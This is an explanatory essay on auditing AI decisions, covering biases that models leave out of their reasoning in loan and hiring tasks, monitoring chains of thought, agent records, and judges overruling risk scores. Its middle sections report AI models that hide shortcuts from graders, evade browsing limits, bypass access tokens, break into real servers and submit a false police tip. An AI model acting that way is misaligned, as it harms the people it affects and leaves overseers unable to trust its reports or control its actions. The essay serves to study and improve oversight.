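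The search found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Some overlap because swapping pronouns and swapping first names count as separate tests of sex. Excluding Grok, all 22 biases by sex favoured women and all 21 by race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks had found biases in the same direction by hand, using the same résumés.

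Among the new findings, three models approved more loans when the application was in flawless English, and two preferred a formal tone. QwQ favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description listed no language requirement. In a small follow-up with four other models, speaking French or German made little difference, while speaking Spanish usually helped, which suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity.

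Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because their strict tests miss borderline cases. Missing those cases makes the count of 52 cautious, but it doesn't mean the size of each effect is underestimated. Effects that just pass a strict test tend to look larger than they are, because chance helped some of them pass.

The search also can't find a factor that o3 never proposed. To test the search on factors o3 did propose, the team instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants and hide this in its reasoning. The search caught 34 of 40 hidden biases. It missed the other six because the model that checked for citations mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for an admission of bias.

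### One fact, two interpretations

In the loan example, the researchers changed a single sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. The debts and income were the same in both. In one response the ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable concern, while in the other the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither response cited religion as a factor. The same thing happened with other facts:

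| What the researchers changed | Average effect | Cited when the decision flipped | Reason for rejecting | Reason for approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion (Claude, loan) | 3.7 points | 12.4% | Debt ratio too high | Creditworthiness outweighs debt ratio |
| Ethnicity (Claude, loan) | 6.0 points | 1.7% | $156,564 is a suspicious income for a janitor | $156,564 is a strong income |
| Sex (Gemini, university) | 4.3 points | 10.9% | Test score of 1130 not competitive | Test score may not reflect ability |
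| Casual or formal wording (larger Gemma, loan) | 4.4 points | 2.4% | Borrowing for a holiday is a red flag | Strong finances outweigh the purpose |

Each explanation is plausible by itself. A loan officer might well question a janitor's claim to earn $156,564, and an applicant given that explanation would have no reason to suspect that ethnicity affected the decision. The problem is visible only when someone compares the two responses.

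The citation rates need careful interpretation, though, because each model judged each version only once and its answers were partly random. When chance flips a decision, reasoning that doesn't mention religion leaves nothing out. The reported significance of the religion result implies roughly 350 flips among the 2,500 pairs, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. Chance could account for as many as 260 of them, so the 12.4 percent figure probably understates how often Claude cited religion when religion changed the decision. The ethnicity result is much stronger. The same arithmetic gives about 150 flips, of which about 120 favoured the minority applicant, and the reasoning cited ethnicity in only two or three.

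### Factors the models did cite

Most of the factors the search considered were not classified as hidden biases. In the six models other than Grok, 83 percent of the factors ruled out were cited in the reasoning too often to count as hidden, and the rest had no significant effect. Some cited factors had far larger effects than any hidden one. In hiring, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, a stated willingness to learn by 18 and international experience by 11.5, and the reasoning cited each of them every time the decision flipped. A rejected applicant could therefore learn a good deal from the model's reasoning, including that the decision had favored someone who lived nearby.

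The 30 percent threshold for labeling a factor "cited" is generous, however, because a factor passes even if the reasoning omits it in two-thirds of the decisions it flips. In practice, few factors were near the threshold. Of those that flipped at least one decision, about a quarter had citation rates of 10 percent or less, more than half had rates above 50 percent, and only 8 percent had rates between 20 and 40 percent.

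A factor that affects a model's decisions can be missing from its stated reasoning in one task but appear there in another. Poor English reduced loan approvals in three models, but in the smaller Gemma it appeared in the reasoning for only 1 percent of the changed decisions. In hiring, English proficiency changed acceptance by 21.5 points and appeared in the reasoning 79 percent of the time. This may be because an employer has a more acceptable reason than a lender to consider an applicant's English.

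Models also differ in their hidden biases. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. Grok shared three of the 30 hidden biases found in the other six models. Ten did not count as hidden biases in Grok because it mentioned the factor, and 17 did not count because the factor had no significant effect.

This openness is less reassuring than it looks, because a model can mention a factor while denying that it matters. In university admissions, Grok's reasoning sometimes cited diversity in an applicant's favor, which an overseer can see and challenge. But in loan decisions it described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If demographics did affect the decision, this denial would mislead an applicant more than silence would, and the search would still drop the factor because the definition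 counts the denial as verbalization.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to mention the factors that affect its decisions. QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. On the loan task, both cited about 97 percent of the factors that significantly affected their decisions, and each had three hidden biases. This comparison did not show the difference that Chua and Evans found with planted cues, but it covered only one pair of models on one task.

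### Biased answers without biased reasoning

A regulator might skip the experiments and search a company's records of its model's reasoning for prejudice. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested how closely biased reasoning correlates with biased answers. They gave five small open models questions about 11 kinds of social bias. In a typical ambiguous question, a restaurant blows up after two people of different races visit it, and the model has to name the culprit or answer that it lacks the information. A larger model then judged whether the reasoning was biased.

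Bias in the models' reasoning was correlated with bias in their answers, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias, so one accounted for less than 36 percent of the variation in the other. A regulator who checked the reasoning for prejudice would miss many biased answers and flag some unbiased ones.

The true link may be somewhat stronger. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including any that came from ordinary mistakes, and they used a model to label the reasoning. Both choices add errors that would tend to weaken a correlation. The models they tested had between 2 and 8 billion weights, which is small even for 2025.

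In another experiment, a model's answers became fairer when its prompt included unbiased reasoning it had written earlier, and less fair when the prompt included biased reasoning. So a model's written reasoning can influence its answer even though the reasoning is a poor guide to whether the answer is biased.

### When a model has to write its steps down

Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before writing each fragment of text. On a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a monitor can read them too.

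In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that a model uses to work out an answer from reasoning that rationalises one. When a task required models to work out the answer through their reasoning, they could hide what they were doing only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions from people or repeated training against the monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also argue for reading models' reasoning to catch an intent to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and warn that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

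Screening job applicants mostly doesn't seem to be a task of this kind. Gao and colleagues asked models for a yes or no on hiring, and the decision models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested write no text at all. Deciding whether a text is positive or negative is a similarly quick judgment. On that task, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that only about 14 percent of the steps DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote were necessary to its answer. Asking the model to explain why each step was needed produced longer reasoning but raised the figure by only about one percentage point. A different prompt raised it to about 21 percent, but accuracy fell from 95 to 76 percent.

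*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a study of conflicting information, supports the same conclusion. It found that when most models reached opposite answers to the same question, their written steps remained very similar and only the closing explanation changed. If nearly the same steps can precede either answer, they can't have much influence on which one the model gives. GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning changed with its answer.

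Some parts of screening may require a model to reason in writing, such as adding up overlapping jobs to find how many years an applicant has spent in sales. An employer can check whether they do by running the same files with and without reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning removed some models' racial bias in certain tests, so it does sometimes change decisions. But even necessary reasoning can be incomplete. A model might have to write out the debt ratio to get it right, and the figure would then be dependable. The model would still have to judge whether the ratio was too high, and the loan applicant's religion affected that judgment.

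### How a penalty can teach silence

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at many tasks and a program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more probable. Models often learn shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that as the company increased this training, models found shortcuts that were more complex and harder to detect. It describes reading the models' written reasoning as a promising way to catch them.

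Lowering a model's score whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut may teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts while it continues to take them. Google estimated the effect of training pressure on the reasoning itself, using a small existing run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

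Suppose a successful solution earns 10 points but loses 8 if the grader detects a shortcut. Suppose also that the grader detects 90 percent of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning and 20 percent of those that aren't.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 |
| Works honestly and succeeds half the time | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 8.4 |

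The penalty makes honest work score better than an admitted shortcut, as the developer intended, but an unmentioned shortcut scores best. The model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without any plan to deceive. Some attempts happen to omit them, and because those attempts score higher, training makes them more common.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned. If shortcuts became 26 percent more common, then every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

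This was one small run that did not involve decisions about people, but the same mechanism could apply to hiring. A developer who penalised reasoning that mentioned an applicant's race would reward a model equally for ignoring race and for using it without mentioning it.

Developers may still decide that training the reasoning is worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that process supervision, in which a grader judges the steps as well as the result, may improve safety even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. It also warns that commercial and technical pressures could eliminate this way of seeing what models are doing.

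On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for this ability didn't exist yet. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). As models become able to work out more before they write anything, fewer tasks will force them to show their steps.

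### Compared with a manager's reasons

Rajwal and colleagues write that their models, "unlike human beings", could make biased decisions without biased thoughts. They did not test people, and Nisbett and Wilson's findings make the contrast doubtful. A manager who prefers men may remember thinking only about experience, much as only debt appeared in the model's reasoning.

Managers also learn what not to write. A company's lawyers may tell interviewers never to put an applicant's age in their notes. Interviewers who follow this advice may still prefer younger people, and an investigator who later read the notes could not tell from them whether they did. Someone reading the reasoning from Google's training run would face the same problem.

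The model's reasoning has one advantage over a manager's testimony, because the model writes it before the decision and the company can store it. The managers gave their explanation after the woman sued. This advantage depends on the prompt putting the reasoning before the answer, but ChatGPT gave its answers about the humanities grants before explaining them.

Lawyers can question a manager under oath about a decision the manager remembers. A language model normally has no memory of the earlier run, so if lawyers ask why it rejected the woman, it will write a new explanation based on whatever text they give it. That explanation is another output they need to test. They can, however, run the case again with one fact changed, which is how Arcuschin and colleagues discovered that the reasons in the loan decisions were incomplete.

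### What an applicant or regulator can infer

If the stored reasoning cites the woman's sex as a reason for rejecting her, she has strong evidence, though her expert should still confirm that changing her recorded sex changes the decision. She learns much less if the reasoning doesn't mention sex.

How much less depends on how open the model is. Let π be an overseer's initial estimate of the chance that sex decided the case, and *q* the chance that the reasoning would have cited sex if it had. Assuming the model never cites sex when it played no part, the estimate after reading reasoning that doesn't mention it is

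π(1 − *q*)/(1 − π*q*).

Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that sex influenced a decision, and the model's stated reasons don't mention sex. If the model would have cited sex only 1.7 percent of the time when it was an influence, the rate for ethnicity in the loan decisions, the omission lowers the estimate to 19.7 percent. If it would have cited sex 79 percent of the time, the rate for English proficiency in hiring, the omission lowers the estimate to 5 percent.

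A regulator can use paired tests to estimate *q* for a particular model, and then knows roughly how much to infer when the model doesn't mention a factor. The tests have to use the same task, and the regulator would have to repeat them whenever the vendor retrained the model, since pressure like that in Google's run could reduce *q* without any visible sign.

A stated reason can pass the test and still be incomplete, like the cherry-picked explanations of a learned model. If three more years of sales experience would have got the woman an interview, her inexperience was a real obstacle. But a man's name might also have got her one, in which case she would still have a case for discrimination.

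A regulator with thousands of stored explanations for loan decisions could take all the applicants with about four years of experience and count how often the reasoning treats this as too little for women and enough for men. Other differences between the applicants might explain a gap, so the regulator would still need paired tests, but the count would show where to run them. Managers seldom write down enough of their reasons for anyone to check their decisions this way.

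All of this requires the reasoning from the original run. A language model can produce a different explanation each time, so a company that has to justify a rejection could run the file repeatedly and hand over the explanation its lawyers prefer. The woman could not tell that explanation from the original unless the company had been required to store the model's reasoning when it made the decision.

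## What an agent's record contains and what cannot be repeated

A company that stores its model's reasoning has a paragraph about each person the model rejected, but nothing about people it never assessed. With an agent, there may be many such people. Suppose the real-estate company stops advertising its sales jobs and gives an agent a web browser, an email account and this instruction: "Find experienced property salespeople nearby, write to the five best and book interviews with anyone who replies."

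The agent searches a professional networking site, which returns 400 profiles. It opens the first 30 and has a second agent summarise them. It then ranks the summaries, writes to five people and books two interviews. This takes about 50 steps, and an action record that covers every step could still have gaps.

| Stage | What the record can contain | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The search terms and the results page | Other searches the agent could have made; why the site put the results in that order |
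| Reading | The text of the 30 profiles | The other 370 profiles, and even the 30 if the software stored only links and the pages have changed |
| Summarising | The summaries from the second agent | Facts it left out, unless someone kept its record too |
| Ranking | The ranking and the reasoning before it | Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention |
| Writing | The five emails and any replies | Whether a candidate or the candidate's own AI assistant replied |
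| Dropping the rest | Often nothing | Any reason for leaving out a particular person |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same difficulty in general terms. The details of a run are spread across components that can change or disappear, and in practice nobody may be able to answer even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool. Some failures happen between agents, when one doesn't pass on information or another doesn't ask for it. If the second agent leaves a candidate's part-time sales work out of a summary, the first agent ranks the candidate without it, and its reasoning may still look sound. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned, so the company needs to keep the site's original output as well as the agent's account of it.

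### The candidates nobody looked at

Suppose the woman's profile was 212th in the search results. The agent stopped reading at number 30, so it never saw her profile and didn't reject her. Her lawyers may find the decision to stop in the record, perhaps with a sentence of reasoning, but the site ranked the results and the company never knew how. They also can't run a paired test on her application, because she never applied.

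Comparing outcomes across groups also becomes harder. A company can count the people who apply for an advertised job, but when an agent searches profiles and writes to candidates, somebody has to decide whom to count. Suppose 160 of the 400 profiles belong to women and the rest to men, but only six of the first 30 belong to women, and the agent writes to one woman and four men. Among the first 30, it has written to one in six women and one in six men. Among all 400, it has written to one in 160 women and one in 60 men.

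| People counted | Women contacted | Men contacted |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 whose profiles the agent opened | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| All 400 in the search results | 1 of 160 (0.6%) | 4 of 240 (1.7%) |

Five emails are too few to prove anything, but the same pattern over a hundred searches could not plausibly be due to chance. An overseer who saw only the profiles the agent opened would find that it treated men and women identically, because the gap arises earlier, from the site's ranking and the agent's decision to read only the top of the list. To find the gap, the company would have to save the whole list of results, including the people the agent ignored, and would often have to guess each person's sex from their name.

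### Why two runs differ

A language model's answer to a single question can change from one run to the next. In an agent the changes accumulate, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If two runs that have matched so far have a probability *p* of matching at the next step, the probability that they match for all *n* steps is

*pⁿ*.

If two runs of an agent have a 98 percent chance of agreeing at each step, the chance that they are identical over 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Over 200 steps, it falls below 2 percent. For 50-step runs to be identical 95 percent of the time, they would need 99.9 percent agreement at every step.

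The formula assumes every step is equally likely to match, which is probably not true of real runs. If 48 of the steps never varied and the other two each matched 60 percent of the time, the chance of an identical run would also be 36 percent. An expert would then need to study only those two steps, which might be the choice of search terms and the decision to stop reading.

The web changes as well. Someone who repeats a December search in March will get new profiles in a new order and can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

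An overseer seldom needs an identical run, though. Two searches with different wording can lead to the same five people. If four-fifths of the runs that diverge still ended in the same decision about a particular candidate, the decision would match in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.8, or about 87 percent, of repeats. An expert can measure the actual rate by running the agent many times.

A single record can be a poor guide to what an agent tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute ran the test 43 times with internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of those runs and affected real people and organisations. A reviewer who read one of the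 43 records at random would have had a 79 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a reviewer who read five would have had about a 31 percent chance, treating the runs as independent.

### Testing an agent on a frozen copy of the web

An expert can remove one source of variation by saving a copy of the websites and running the agent on the copy. She can then randomly assign men's and women's names to the profiles and compare how often the agent writes to each group. The comparison is still valid if the agent takes different steps each time.

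Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues did something similar for shopping agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models they tested favoured the top row of the page but differed in which columns they preferred. The experiment used products, but the same design would suit candidates on a results page.

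The number of steps needed depends heavily on the design. Suppose the agent contacts five of 30 candidates, and the expert wants to detect a gap of 3.5 percentage points between men's and women's names. She needs about 870 outcomes for each sex, by the formula used for the résumé audits. If she changes the name on only one profile, each run gives one outcome, so she needs 1,740 runs, or 87,000 steps. Randomising the names on all 30 profiles gives her the same number of outcomes in 58 runs, or 2,900 steps, though her analysis then has to allow for the candidates in each run competing for five places. A small company could afford the second design, at least for one task.

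Mitchell and colleagues say that most organisations using agents can't afford comprehensive tests of multi-step behaviour, which cost much more than tests of single answers. AI developers can do more testing. According to Park's Korean-language summary of an Anthropic report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times to measure average performance and catch rare behaviour.

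A frozen copy also has to contain more than the original record. A new run may open profile 31, which the first agent never saw, and if the copy lacks that page, the test no longer works. To test the search itself, the expert would need the site's own search engine. Park says AI developers have usually tested web searches on the live internet because nobody can realistically imitate the web for a task that involves finding obscure information. Developers also want scores they can compare with those of other models tested the same way.

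### Restarting a run from the middle

If the company has kept a full record, an expert can restart the agent partway through, with everything before that point unchanged. Anthropic used this method, which it calls resampling, in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. The tests should have had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and Claude models broke into real systems. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so restarting from the beginning each time would have been slow.

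In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the run, the model continued the attack in most of the repeats, and the company concluded that the original outcome may have been luck. Someone who read only the record of the original run might have wrongly concluded that the model would stop whenever it identified a target as real.

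Restarting the agent also lets the expert edit what it sees and compare how it acts with and without the change. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Edits that made this less plausible hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief probably hadn't determined them. Anthropic had relied on such statements in its first account of the incidents in July, and admitted in September that it should not have based such strong claims on them.

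The woman's expert could use this method on a candidate the agent did consider. The expert would repeatedly restart the run from just after the summaries arrived, with a man's name on that candidate's summary, and count how often the agent wrote to the candidate. She would need a simulated email account to avoid sending hundreds of real invitations. Because the method keeps the search results fixed, she couldn't use it to learn how people like the woman ended up 212th.

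Agents may also behave differently in a simulation than in the real world. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for the real world. Tests for hiring bias have the same weakness, since models can often recognise them as tests.

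### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic widened its search of stored records after the cybersecurity incidents, and in October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of less serious cases. Claude had exploited basic software flaws to run commands on outside servers, submitted forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

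These were ordinary tasks, not hacking exercises, and the models were trying to finish them. According to Park, one model needed a scientific tool that a university hosted. When the tool returned an error, the model used a flaw in the university's server to run the calculation there. Another model found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly.

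The best-known case began on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending information to the police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the killer.

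Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but according to the report, these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Checking the agent's actions against this list might have found nothing wrong, since whether a false sighting counts as destructive is a matter of judgment. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but expects ambiguous tasks to come up daily in ordinary use.

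The police department's system marked the email about the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic found the submission in its test records on 28 September and shut down the test process. It told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident was unacceptable.

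### What the records allowed afterwards

The stored run showed Anthropic which model had submitted the tip, when, under what instructions and in what words. The police could match this to the entry in their own files. A company investigating a false tip from an employee would rarely have such a complete account. The record is weaker evidence of why the model submitted the tip. Anthropic believes Claude was only producing example content for its task. This is plausible given the instruction, but nobody can test it by repeating the run on the live site without risking another false tip.

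Stored records also allowed searches on a scale no organisation could attempt with its human employees' work. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records. This scan missed a set that also had internet access, so Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, only in August, while collecting records for METR, an outside organisation it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The late discovery of the fourth incident is good evidence for keeping records even when nobody plans to read them.

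### Why they gave no timely warning

The tip was in Anthropic's records for 72 days before anyone there found it, and in the police department's for longer. Both organisations still had their records and could read them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the delay largely to the order of Anthropic's review. The company began in July with cybersecurity tests and ended with tests it considered lower-risk, such as the one with random webpages. That order was reasonable given what the company knew, but it left an agent acting on strangers' websites with little supervision because its task looked harmless.

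Meanwhile, other agents kept making similar mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests sent 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic discovered them. In a related test, Claude had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but it sometimes pressed the submit button because it expected another confirmation page. If someone had promptly examined the May application or the July tip, Anthropic might have prevented the 19 applications in August.

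A record can give a warning only if something checks it while the agent is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This would have been a strong defence in the cybersecurity tests, but it might not have stopped the tip even if it had been running in July, because the agent was supposed to have internet access and had not escaped a test environment. In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

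The last nine days of the delay had a different cause. Anthropic had found the tip and thought it serious enough to stop the test, but it didn't tell the police until it had finished what it called a technical review. Better logging would not have shortened that wait, though a rule requiring prompt notice to anyone an agent has affected might have.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

People outside a company can sometimes notice an agent's behaviour before the company acts on it. The operator of one link-shortening service reported Claude's use of it to Anthropic, though Anthropic had already found the behaviour. But in the tip to the Philadelphia police, the model left the name and contact fields blank. An officer who opened it would have thought it came from an anonymous witness, and could not have traced it to Anthropic or to the one run, among thousands, that sent it.

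Researchers have proposed ways for people on the receiving end of an agent's actions to trace the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites an argument by Alan Chan and colleagues that overseeing agents requires new forms of "visibility". Chan and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers three measures: identifiers that show an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier on the police form could have pointed to the agent's developer and the particular run.

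An identifier doesn't establish that anyone authorised the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose establishing authorisation by extending the systems that let people use one account to sign in to many websites. A person would issue the agent a credential stating whom it acts for and what it may do, and a website could check the credential before accepting a request. The real-estate company's credential might permit the agent to search for candidates and write to them but not to reject anyone. A candidate who received an email could then find out which company was responsible, even if a recruitment firm had supplied the agent.

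These proposals help people whom an agent contacts and organisations whose sites it uses, but not the woman at number 212, who received no message and has no reason to think an agent was looking. A website could record which agents searched it and which profiles they opened, but the record would be useful only if the website told her or a regulator.

An identifier is also of little use if the record it points to doesn't exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the safety filters and the logging on conversations with outside contractors. These were chats, not agent runs, but a company could lose an agent's record through the same kind of mistake, and the record might be missing precisely where other safeguards were off too.

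The EU's AI Act will require hiring systems to log events automatically, but those logs may contain only times, tool names and links. To reconstruct the recruitment agent's search, an expert would also need the model version and instructions, the full text of every page and message the agent received, the search results it didn't open, and the second agent's record. Much of this is personal information about people who never applied for a job, so keeping it all for years could affect their privacy as well as cost the company money.

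The company also has to make these choices early. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and found that they oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the results. Only the first two happen early enough to determine what the software will store. If the company saved 30 profiles in December, nobody can recover the other 370 as they were then.

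## How much of the record people and AI monitors check

Even if the real-estate company had saved all 400 profiles, someone would still have to look at them. Suppose a manager needs 30 seconds to check each of the agent's 50 steps. One search would take 25 minutes to check, and a hundred searches a week would take nearly 42 hours, more than a full-time job. The company will probably check a few searches and trust the rest, or get software to do the checking.

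With the points table, there is much less to read. A manager can see that the woman scored 48 points but once ran a sales team, and interview her anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that overrides like this bring back the ambiguity of human judgment, but point out that with proper regulation outsiders can see exactly when they happen. When managers decided everything themselves, there was no rule against which to count exceptions. With a score stored next to each decision, the woman's lawyers could count how many men and how many women got an interview with fewer than 50 points.

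### When judges and caseworkers overrule a score

Much of the research on overrides comes from American courts, where judges often see a risk score for a defendant but don't have to follow it. In 2011 Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 using twelve questions about things like earlier convictions and missed court dates. Judges saw only whether the result was low, moderate or high. That June the legislature recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which a defendant has to pay to go home before trial. In the months before, about 90 percent of cases had fallen into those two categories, but *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of them.

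In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that recommending leniency to judges increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Judges received this recommendation for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, although the two groups were nearly alike. The score gave judges no new information about these defendants. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would bear for mistakes, because the legislature would share it if someone committed a crime after release.

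Without that protection, judges have more reason to overrule lenient advice than harsh advice. People notice when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a jailed one would have. Hiring managers are in a similar position, since a bad hire is easier to notice than a good applicant they turned away.

More than half of the initial change in Kentucky had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020), and judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. The article also describes a 2019 study that found that judges were more likely to overrule a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. This supports the argument that overrides leave useful evidence. The state had recorded each defendant's risk category, so researchers could compare Black and white defendants in the same category, though these defendants may still have differed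 in ways the twelve questions did not cover.

The fact that a judge overruled a risk score doesn't show that the judge was wrong. Virginia uses a risk score to identify nonviolent offenders who could be kept out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. Judges were also lenient towards many young defendants with high scores. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4.

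An overseer who counted each of these decisions as an error would have misunderstood the judges' aims. But the scores did not robustly reduce reoffending, and judges' discretion led to unequal treatment. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct when they overruled it. Most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a contested election, when public attention was greater. But they soon went back to their usual habits,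 and misconduct before trial hardly changed.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program that scored reports of possible abuse or neglect to help them decide which families to investigate. A technical fault caused it to show wrong scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could probably do this because they had other information about the family to compare with the score, which a reviewer who sees only the system's output lacks.

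### Reviewers of biased hiring advice

Employers often keep a person in the process to catch an AI system's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. They also tested whether reviewers would correct a racially biased system.

They recruited participants online in the United States and showed them a job description with five invented résumés, all from men. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth plainly lacked the right experience. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who left out the unqualified applicant had to favour one racial group by two to one. Each participant chose once without advice and then three times with recommendations that the researchers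 had simulated. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 sets of choices. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| One applicant from each group | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
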